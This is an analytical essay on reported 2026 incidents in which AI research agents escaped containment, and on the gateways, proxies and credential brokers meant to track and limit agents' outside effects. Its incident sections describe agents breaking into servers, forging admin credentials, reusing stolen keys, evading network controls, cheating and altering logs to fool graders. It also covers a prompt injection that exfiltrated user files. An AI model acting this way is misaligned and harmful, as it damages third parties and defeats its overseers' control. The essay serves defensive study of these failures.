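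OpenAI made the connection on July 20, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. On July 19, a monitoring tool had flagged odd use of Artifactory's permissions, which at first seemed unrelated. The investigation led to an account on an outside storage service, where responders found Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

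OpenAI therefore identified its own agents by comparing its records with Hugging Face's, much as Salas recovered missing effects by comparing a ledger with an outside service's journal. This worked because Hugging Face, the victim, had noticed the attack, kept good records and agreed to share them. A dormant website with one volunteer might not have done any of these things.

### Twenty-two accounts removed, and a key that made more

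In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and terminated six groups of containers. The exact numbers suggest a thorough search, but all these objects were on OpenAI's own systems, so they are not external effects. OpenAI could list the users on its own server and delete the ones it didn't recognise. It has published the number of accounts but not which run created each, so outsiders can't tell whether it traced the accounts to runs.

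OpenAI had much less control over the storage account. The account belonged to a customer of a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and the agents had found its login in a public archive. They used it from July 9 to July 13 to hold attack files, stolen credentials and replies from other services. OpenAI found the account by analysing a file the agents had left there, then arranged for the public files to be preserved and removed. It had no broker entry to delete, no recovery mailbox and no right to change the password.

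Agents also sent results through public text-sharing sites, webhooks and temporary tunnels, and used another stranger's application as a base for attacks. OpenAI lists these kinds of use but gives no total for the outside objects, whereas the clean-up produced exact numbers ("22" and "311") where OpenAI owned the server.

On July 19, agents running a different internal model found a signing key, and code for using it, that earlier runs had left in a readable part of Artifactory's cache. The key let them create administrator credentials at will, so deleting any one account or token would have achieved little while it still worked. Artifactory had also issued some agents access tokens valid for a year, far longer than an evaluation lasts. A broker has trouble catching derived credentials like these. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from the research environment.

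On the same day, agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, from the service where OpenAI stored them. A broker has to store its secrets somewhere. If an agent can read that store, it no longer needs the broker, and the operator has to replace every secret in the store.

OpenAI's experience offers some evidence for keeping records outside the agent. In some runs, models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automatic graders, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. OpenAI could later search millions of runs for similar behaviour.

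OpenAI seems to have had plenty of raw records but too few entries that identified an outside object. Extracting such entries afterwards is expensive. *Wikipedia’yı çökerten gizem çözüldü* (2026), an article in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, reports that OpenAI now spends more than half a million dollars a day reviewing logs. An integration that saves an object's identifier when the agent creates the object would avoid some of that work, but only for actions that go through the integration.

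### The German wiki

A separate group of agents had permission to use the web but not to post on it, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, which relays a Reuters investigation. From May 24, these agents posted on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, to share answers to timed research tasks.

The first person known to have dealt with the posts was a moderator, who took them for spam and cleaned them up on June 2. The incident became public on September 4, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and about 18,000 posts when they included other sites.

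The researchers built this list from the wiki's edit history, which still contained the pages that the moderator had deleted. Each entry belonged to a particular page, so the history identified the outside objects better than many gateway logs would. It was much worse at identifying the agents, which posted under more than 3,700 names they had made up. Those names may not correspond to 3,700 agents. About 98.5 percent of the edits came from addresses at Microsoft's cloud service, which hosts many companies' software. The names and addresses pointed only to a likely operator, whereas a verified agent identity would have tied each post to a run.

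Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company could list, or when. Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the wiki on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day, although Willison's timeline includes a last burst on July 1 and 2. If those visitors were staff investigating the posts, OpenAI knew within 28 days of the first post, while the public found out after 103 days. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company confirmed the episode only after Reuters published the story and did not say when it learned of the episode. The European Commission also confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki but did not confirm the date.

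OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and described it in research publications. But it classed the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it within a day of making the connection. A better operation log would not have shortened the wiki delay if the staff who read it had filed the entries under research. Besides a log, an operator needs someone responsible for telling the owner of each affected site.

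### More sites whenever somebody looked

Within five days of the report, outsiders had identified at least 12 more sites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes nearly 30 edits on a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. Agents had also reused exposed keys to get public crime statistics from an FBI site. They requested one Vanderbilt University page tens of thousands of times. The university published a log of such requests, so these reads made the agents' queries and one person's key public.

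PYMNTS counts six sets of independent investigators, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites. In principle, the overlap between their lists could be used to estimate how many sites remain unfound, by the same method as comparing a gateway's log with an alias mailbox. The estimate would be too low, because outsiders can search only what is public and would miss private repositories and password-protected accounts.

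A complete list, if one exists, has to come from the operator. In a letter dated September 9, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI to provide, by September 24, all the websites and other channels its agents had used to coordinate and get around its controls. He also asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 posts on public sites.

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways during the summer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

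Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. It also found activity aimed at other agencies, some of it "not clearly attributable to OpenAI", according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). Transluce had also sent OpenAI new details, found on the open web, about what some of OpenAI's own agents had done. OpenAI is notifying affected organisations as its review continues. Most of the activity it has examined so far was ordinary reading of public pages.

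Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, searched its own systems and published the result on October 5. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation found failed attempts to misuse a note-taking service and unapproved edits, some of which tried to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), almost all the edits were tests on pages that ordinary readers don't see, and the foundation only "believes" that OpenAI ran the agents. The foundation also thinks that their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Sabah presents that link as established, though the foundation did not.

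The Wikimedia Foundation published a file of the edits so that volunteers can check and undo them one by one. An operator should be able to provide this kind of list. Wikimedia could make one because it has engineers and detailed logs, but it had to start from a suspicion. Capital's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au provocat haos pe serverele Wikipedia*, a secondhand account in Romanian, says OpenAI has acknowledged improper agent activity involving hundreds of organisations. If that is right, most of those organisations are probably less well equipped than Wikimedia to make such a list.

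### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent got past the access restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* says OpenAI told the Australian authorities only on September 10, at least ten weeks later. The company found no sign that the agent had opened patients' records. CPO Magazine says the portal appeared to have had a serious weakness.

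This case doesn't fit neatly into a list of external effects, because neither outlet reports that the agent changed anything. An operator could delete every account, key and post its agents had made and still be unable to tell Australia what the agent had read. For that, the operator needs a full record of requests and replies. A gateway that decrypts traffic at the proxy can keep one, but an operator who logs only writes to save space wouldn't have it.

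### Incidents at outside testers, and at Anthropic

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, responded fastest. On July 25, it began an evaluation in which agents attacked simulated networks. It switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and that AISI contained the activity within about an hour. AISI identified 19 events outside the permitted scope, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another company's models. It told OpenAI on August 3.

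In one of the two events, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside network providers, as the shop's agent did at its three services. It also reused a GitHub token that an agent built by another company had left in public. In the other event, GPT-5.6 Sol made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. OpenAI's account says that this setup came down when the evaluation ended, but not whether anybody closed the registered accounts.

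AISI said its own instructions may have been one cause. They named the networks the agents could attack but didn't specify how the agents could use the open internet, so the agents may have thought that registering an account was acceptable. A gateway with a list of permitted operations would have established in advance whether they could register one, and would have recorded any attempt to do something not on the list.

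Irregular, a testing company, told models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it to them. The made-up name of a practice target happened to match a real web address, so a model attacked the real site and then operated it with credentials it had found. An enforced proxy with a short list of permitted hosts would probably have blocked that connection, and its log of blocked connections would have revealed the configuration mistake.

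Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests with a similar misconfiguration. SentiSense's *OpenAI Uncovers Rogue AI Agents Hacking Outside Its Network* reports that Anthropic found the incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 test sessions. As at OpenAI, the records existed, but nobody had extracted the external effects from them.

Extracting them may not be enough. Suppose a model in such a test published a harmful package in a public software index, and strangers' machines installed and ran it. Publishing passes the identifier-and-inverse test because the operator can record the package's name and withdraw it. But the log would omit the second-order effects, the package's runs on those machines, and withdrawing the package would not remove it from machines that had already installed it.

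### The cases side by side

The last column of this table is a judgement, because nobody has rerun these incidents with a full gateway in place.

| Case | What the agents left or did | Who found it | Delay | Component that would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | Administrator accounts, message repositories | OpenAI, after an outage | 9 days for the first administrator accounts | Agent identity, to show which run made them |
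| Hugging Face | Relay programs, copied data, altered systems | Hugging Face | 9 days before OpenAI made the link | Operation log, if the traffic had gone through it |
| Stranger's storage account | Attack files and stolen credentials | OpenAI, from a file left there | 11 days | Broker, by refusing a credential it never issued |
| German wiki | About 17,000 posts | A moderator, then outside researchers | Perhaps 28 days for OpenAI, 103 for the public | Operation log and agent identity |
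| Wikimedia | Test edits | Wikimedia | About 5 months after the May outage | Operation log and agent identity |
| Medicare portal | Unauthorised access, no reported change | OpenAI notified Australia | At least 10 weeks before Australia heard | Operation log that includes reads |
| AISI's tests | Registered accounts, a public server | AISI | Up to 3 days | Alias, to get back into the accounts |
| Anthropic's tests | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic, on review | Not reported | Operation log, to show what the agents did there |

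Some of the delays end when the operator noticed the incident, and others end when a victim or the public heard about it, because those are the dates that companies and reporters have published. The table also includes only incidents that somebody discovered. It would omit agents that used a private account on an obscure service and attracted no attention, so the true delays may be longer.

An operation log would have helped in most of the cases, but only if the agents' actions had passed through the gateway. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents reached the internet by exploiting the package server, so an integration for Hugging Face would have recorded nothing. The wiki agents also shared ways to get blocked requests past the controls, so even a rule against submitting forms might not have stopped them.

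Being able to delete a broker's entry would have been of limited use, because the agents repeatedly used credentials that had never belonged to their operator: the Hugging Face tokens, the storage account, the keys for crime statistics and the GitHub token. A broker could at most have blocked or replaced these credentials in outgoing requests. OpenAI's shared Artifactory credential is the clearest exception, and giving each agent its own credential would have made that server's records much more useful.

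Email aliases would have helped operators least in listing what their agents did. Only AISI's case involved a reported registration with an outside provider. In the other cases, agents took over existing accounts or posted on sites open to anyone, and neither action would have triggered a welcome message to an operator's mailbox. An operator who used the alias mailbox as the second record for these agents would have badly underestimated what they did. The method is better suited to an ordinary business agent that signs up for services.

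These agents were also a hard test for any gateway, because they were closer to an agent that deliberately evades control than to a careless one. They were cheating on difficult tasks, and some tried to deceive the automatic graders, although OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. OpenAI also reports that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the same evaluation can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's public products. The company built this evaluation itself after the incident, but the result suggests that the failures on the package server would be much rarer with a deployed agent.

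### OpenAI's rebuilt network controls

OpenAI initially denied all outgoing network access to workloads in the affected environment on July 20. Its long-term plan bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service. They may use only a cached-access service, and only for specific tasks. Other research workloads can also use that service, but need case-by-case approval, including for fetching live pages.

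The words "through another service" matter most, because the agents got out by an indirect route. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach. Each high-risk workload also has two independent layers of network control, one at its sandbox and another at the surrounding cluster, and technical measures are meant to stop workloads from changing their own boundaries. These changes follow Anderson's requirements closely. OpenAI also plans to have its models attack the controls regularly, which should catch gaps that configuration changes introduce.

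OpenAI also now uses monitors that read the models' reasoning and actions and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible but made in hindsight, since the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

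OpenAI's published plan is mostly about containing agents and detecting escapes. It doesn't include a register of the objects agents create outside, showing which run created each object and how to revoke it. Such a register would stay empty for a workload with no route out, so OpenAI's priorities are reasonable. It would be more useful for workloads that are still allowed to fetch live pages, and for the outside effects the company is still tracing.

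In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites, which suggests it did not consider its safeguards sufficient. According to the Los Angeles Times, it will resume only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards, and it expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

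## What a gateway costs its users and operators

OpenAI has good reason to accept severe network controls because its agents broke into other people's servers. A shop owner who wants a newsletter has less reason to accept them and will notice every time one interferes.

### Delay and false alarms

Policy checks add little delay to each call. Yuan and colleagues sent 1,000 consecutive tool calls through Aegis on a local deployment and measured a median added delay of 8.3 milliseconds, including the trip to the gateway and back. The delay exceeded 23.1 milliseconds for one call in a hundred. The model itself commonly takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

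Kodathala's figure of 0.03 milliseconds covers only the gateway's own decision, not the network, so it isn't comparable. Kodathala also cites a median of 53 milliseconds for another system, which looks up its policy in a cloud service. At 53 milliseconds each, 500 calls would add less than half a minute. None of these figures includes the time a proxy needs to decrypt traffic.

When Aegis holds a call for human review, the agent stops completely until somebody answers, for up to five minutes. A five-minute wait is about 36,000 times the median delay on an ordinary call.

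Yuan and colleagues also ran 500 harmless calls through Aegis, and six of them (1.2 percent) set off a false alarm. All six were database queries with alternative conditions joined by "or", which resemble a common attack. An agent that never queries a database might therefore set off no false alarms, while one that does so all day would set off many until the operator adds an exception. The 1.2 percent rate is only a rough guide for other tasks, since it implies a 70 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 100 calls only if false alarms are random. The drop from 100 to 80 percent in Kodathala's banking test is an even rougher guide, because a single blocked payment caused it.

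A gateway can also increase the bill for using the model. Redpanda's *MCP Gateway* estimates that sending the definitions of more than 50 tools with every request uses 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge). Redpanda sells a feature that avoids this, so the estimate may be too high. A gateway that shows the agent only the tools it is allowed to use also reduces the cost.

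### Tasks that fail under restrictions

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how restrictions affect an agent's work. They gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, three times each, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy. That policy sent all traffic through a proxy with a fixed list of 205 domains, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 percent.

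The network list probably caused only a small part of the drop in the success rate. The researchers also tested the agents without administrator rights but with an open network and writable files. On the 82 tasks that they could show to be solvable under the strict policy, removing administrator rights alone lowered the average success rate from 72.5 to 66.9 percent. Adding all the other restrictions lowered it by only another 1.8 points, to 65.1 percent. The network list on its own might still lower the rate by more than 1.8 points, since some tasks may have needed both administrator rights and a blocked host.

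The allowlist omitted 21 of the 30 domains that the tasks' reference solutions used. On its own, though, it made only one task impossible, because that task needed a file available only from Hugging Face. For the other affected tasks, a permitted host had an equivalent, but finding it took effort. When the proxy refused requests to the usual source of a statistics package, agents tried one mirror after another until they found a copy in a permitted repository.

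Agents rarely gave up. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0 to 16.4 percent. Runs with any network refusals averaged 10.5 of them. In 100 runs of one task, the success rate stayed at 84 percent but the median cost nearly tripled, mostly because the agent built workarounds. Operators who treat a burst of refusals as a warning should therefore expect many false alarms from agents that are only looking for software. The proxy in this study returned only an error code. A refusal that named the rule and explained how to request an exception might save agents some of this effort, but the researchers didn't test one.

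Blocking the network completely mainly harms tasks that have to send something. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested one local model on harmless tasks. With no network, 6 of 8 runs succeeded in one set and 12 of 24 in another, and all 14 failures were on tasks that required an upload. The uploads worked again once a program outside the sandbox sent approved requests for the agent. In a separate test, a rule that permitted only one exact text rejected versions with harmless formatting differences. The study is small, but it supports the basic case for using a gateway instead of a sealed sandbox.

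### Software that breaks

Some programs need a separate setting before they trust the certificates of a proxy that decrypts traffic. Istari Digital's *Proxy Configuration* describes a program whose users must specify a file containing the proxy's certificate and can't turn off the check. Other programs use certificate pinning, accepting only certificates their developer chose in advance. These programs can't work through a decrypting proxy, so the operator has to let their traffic pass unread or do without them.

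Programs also differ in which settings they read to find the proxy. GitLab (2021) compared common tools and found that curl ignored upper-case HTTP_PROXY but accepted upper-case HTTPS_PROXY, while wget accepted only lower-case names. If the network blocks traffic that bypasses the proxy, a tool that misses the setting will fail, and its user may not guess why.

Other failures occur because Varlock's proxy supports only HTTP/1.1, an older version of the web's protocol, on hosts where it attaches secrets. Varlock's *Running the proxy* lists curl, git and wget as compatible because they switch to that version automatically. But gRPC, which programs use to call one another, and WebSockets, which carry live updates, don't work on those hosts. Many databases and mail servers don't use HTTP, so an operator who blocks all non-HTTP traffic needs another recorded route for them. Some software also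 checks a key's format before sending it and rejects an unrealistic placeholder, so Varlock lets operators specify a realistic one.

If a service has no integration, the owner can build one, let the agent use a browser whose log doesn't identify objects, or do the step by hand. The owner also has to do the step by hand at sites that refuse aliases. Each manual step takes a few minutes, including the time to record it.

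### What fewer prompts prove

Operators often handle exceptions by asking a person. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that putting its coding agent in a sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. Inside the sandbox, the agent can change files in its working folder and contact approved hosts without asking, but the user still has to confirm each new domain.

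The figure is good evidence that a fixed boundary can replace most step-by-step prompts. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the reduction or how many people took part. It counted only prompts, so the figure can't show whether people answered the remaining ones more carefully or whether more tasks failed. A fuller gateway might also need more exceptions than this sandbox does.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93 percent of prompts, and that they paid less attention to each prompt the more they saw. Many approvals were surely correct, since most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often.

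### A research task with 30 unfamiliar sites

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to compare the stall fees at 30 regional markets. Each market has its own website, none of which is on the shop's list. Three of the sites show their fees only after a visitor submits a form. The owner usually notices a request after ten minutes and takes one minute to decide, and the agent waits for each answer before continuing.

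| | Strict list | Case-by-case approval | Open reading, restricted writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites the agent can read at the start | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Decisions for the owner | 30, in one batch | 30, one at a time | 3 |
| Owner's attention | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time spent waiting for the owner to notice | 10 minutes, for one batch | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| New sites where the agent may submit forms | 30, unless the rules limit methods | 30, unless the rules limit methods | 3 |

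Under the strict list, the agent must first find the sites through a permitted search engine and give the owner their names. Afterwards, the list contains 30 entries the shop may never need again, and somebody has to remove them.

Case-by-case approval is the worst option here. The owner has little basis for refusing an unfamiliar market's website from its name alone, so they will probably approve all 30 and pay less attention as they go. If requests expired after five minutes, as they do in Aegis, an owner who took ten minutes would miss most of them.

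With open reading, the agent can do nearly all the work without interruption. The list of leftovers is also easier to check, because the agent could submit forms at only three new sites. But read requests can carry information out, and a few sites change something when they receive one. Open reading therefore suits public research by an agent that has no confidential data and sends no login with its reads.

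### What the operator has to maintain

Someone has to keep the lists current, and a list copied from elsewhere needs work. Davidovich and colleagues adapted theirs from the default list for an Anthropic product, and it still omitted most of the domains the tasks normally used. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which covers the training of an AI model, describes a proxy with an audit mode that can log what a rule would block without blocking it. An operator could run a new list in this mode for a week and fix the obvious omissions before enforcing it.

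Permitting a host can also permit more than the operator intended. The proxy in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, allowed connections to Anthropic's own API, which the product needs. Someone then showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's files through that API to an attacker's account. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests carrying the session's own token. The company notes that the proxy it had built itself failed even though the established isolation software worked, so an operator who builds a gateway should budget for testing it.

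If a gateway fails, every agent that depends on it can stop working. In an early version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and any failure at start-up made the product unusable. If a proxy, a broker and an integration each work 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, all three work together 99.7 percent of the time, which means about 26 hours of interruption a year. The operator could let agents connect directly during an interruption, but the list would then be missing their actions from a time when something had gone wrong. Running several copies of the gateway reduces interruptions but adds complexity. In Kodathala's design, the copies must share a record of used messages, or an attacker could replay a used message to a copy that hadn't seen it.

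The broker also puts every secret in one place. Kodathala's gateway encrypts its stored secrets with a master key that the gateway itself holds, and Kodathala accepts that an attacker who fully controls the gateway's machine defeats the design. The usual alternative, which Help Net Security describes, is also unsafe because teams copy keys into each agent's configuration file on every laptop and build machine. A stolen file exposes some of the keys, whereas a stolen store exposes all of them. But one store is easier to guard and monitor than fifty laptops, and an operator can limit the damage by giving each team a separate store.

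A gateway's log adds another store of sensitive data that could be stolen. In the demonstration set-up that Help Net Security examined, Tuskira's gateway saves the full text of requests to the model and its replies, up to 1 MiB each, so that an operator can read them in the console. At 1,000 calls a day, the log could gain nearly 2 GiB of prompts, code and customers' details daily, though one setting turns this off. The supplied configuration also lets the gateway connect to the machine it runs on, for local testing, and Tuskira tells operators to remove this permission on shared systems. These defaults make a first trial easier, but an operator who puts the trial version into service has to review them and bind each key to a profile, so a safe installation takes longer than the quick start suggests.

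Deleting old log entries protects privacy but can destroy evidence. Kodathala's gateway erases the encrypted contents of old entries and keeps their hashes, so the chain still shows whether anyone altered the record. But if an erased reply contained an API key's identifier, the owner could no longer use the log to find that key. The operator should therefore store identifiers separately until somebody has revoked the objects they refer to. Keeping full records of reads for long is harder to justify, but a 30-day limit would have been too short for the Medicare case, in which OpenAI notified Australia at least ten weeks after the access.

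Isolation can also hide agents from a company's other security tools. Businesses asked Anthropic why the software that monitors their computers couldn't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Whether friction drives people to ungoverned agents

Critics of strict gateways can argue that friction reduces the share of agent actions that go through the gateway. If the approved agent keeps failing, an employee may use a personal agent on a personal laptop, and none of its effects will appear in the company's records. The company cares about coverage across all the agents its staff use.

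Suppose a strict gateway records 98 percent of the effects of the agents behind it, but staff do 40 percent of their agent work outside it. If work inside and outside the gateway produces effects at the same rate, the company's records contain 0.98 × 0.60, or about 59 percent, of all the effects. A looser gateway that records 90 percent and keeps 95 percent of the work would give about 86 percent. These numbers are invented, but a slightly stricter gateway can reduce the share of effects recorded in this way if it leads staff to work outside it.

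Using a gateway can be easier than working without one. When a broker supplies the keys, a developer doesn't have to find, copy and replace them for each agent. Varlock's proxy starts an agent with one command, and common tools work through it unchanged. Sun (2026) reports in *Use agentgateway to Mediate MCP and LLM Traffic at Solo.io* that Solo.io put its internal agents behind a gateway without modifying them or their tool servers.

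Neither side has direct evidence. The costs that Davidovich and colleagues measured, and experienced users' tendency to approve actions automatically, suggest that people would avoid a burdensome gateway, but neither finding shows anyone moving work to an ungoverned agent. On the other side, Solo.io makes the gateway that Sun describes, and Varlock's instructions show that its product needs little set-up but don't show how many people keep using it. Anthropic's reduction in prompts is the best support for the reply, because the more restricted agent there interrupted its users less. A company could test this directly by comparing card statements and service sign-ups from before and after it introduced a gateway.

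The reply is most convincing for developers who use popular services through ordinary command-line tools, and least convincing for people who depend on a service with no integration, because they have to wait for someone to build one before they can use the service through the gateway.

### An individual, a company and an AI laboratory

| | Individual | Company | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
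| Largest cost | Set-up time and attention | Lists, integrations and support for staff | Separate rules for each task, and log review |
| If the gateway fails | One person's agent stops | Many teams stop | Training and test runs stop |
| Whose data is in the log | Mostly the owner's and their contacts' | Staff's and customers' | Models' work, and any outside data they reached |
| Pull towards ungoverned agents | Strong, since nobody else enforces the rules | Strong where the approved agent often fails | Weaker, since training runs need the laboratory's computers |

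The shop's owner can get much of the benefit cheaply with a ready-made broker, aliases at the shop's own domain and unrestricted reading. They have no staff to maintain a long list of hosts, so Varlock's default of letting traffic to unlisted hosts pass untouched suits them. But it also means the owner can't rely on the proxy to limit where the agent registers.

A company can afford to build more integrations because it can spread the cost of each one across hundreds of employees. It also has obligations that the shop's owner mostly lacks. Staff may object to a log of everything they ask an agent, and a manager who can read it may use it for purposes unrelated to security. Restricting access to the log and separating identifiers from message text would help with privacy and cleanup.

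An AI laboratory has the most to lose from a gap in the gateway and must put the most effort into closing it. The developers of *Avalon-M1* turned off network access where they could, but some tasks needed packages or other models. They found that one list per host wasn't enough, because a software registry can contain the finished solution to the agent's task. So they wrote rules for particular tasks, and switched from a set-up policy to the agent's policy before the agent ran its first command.

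Restrictions can also distort a laboratory's results. Seven of the 89 tasks in Davidovich and colleagues' study could not be solved under the strict policy, and on two others the original grading program rejected valid work because it checked the wrong place. A laboratory that trained a model on such tasks would penalise it for failures caused by the policy or the grader. Checking every task under the final network rules takes staff time, but probably costs much less than OpenAI reportedly spends on reviewing logs.
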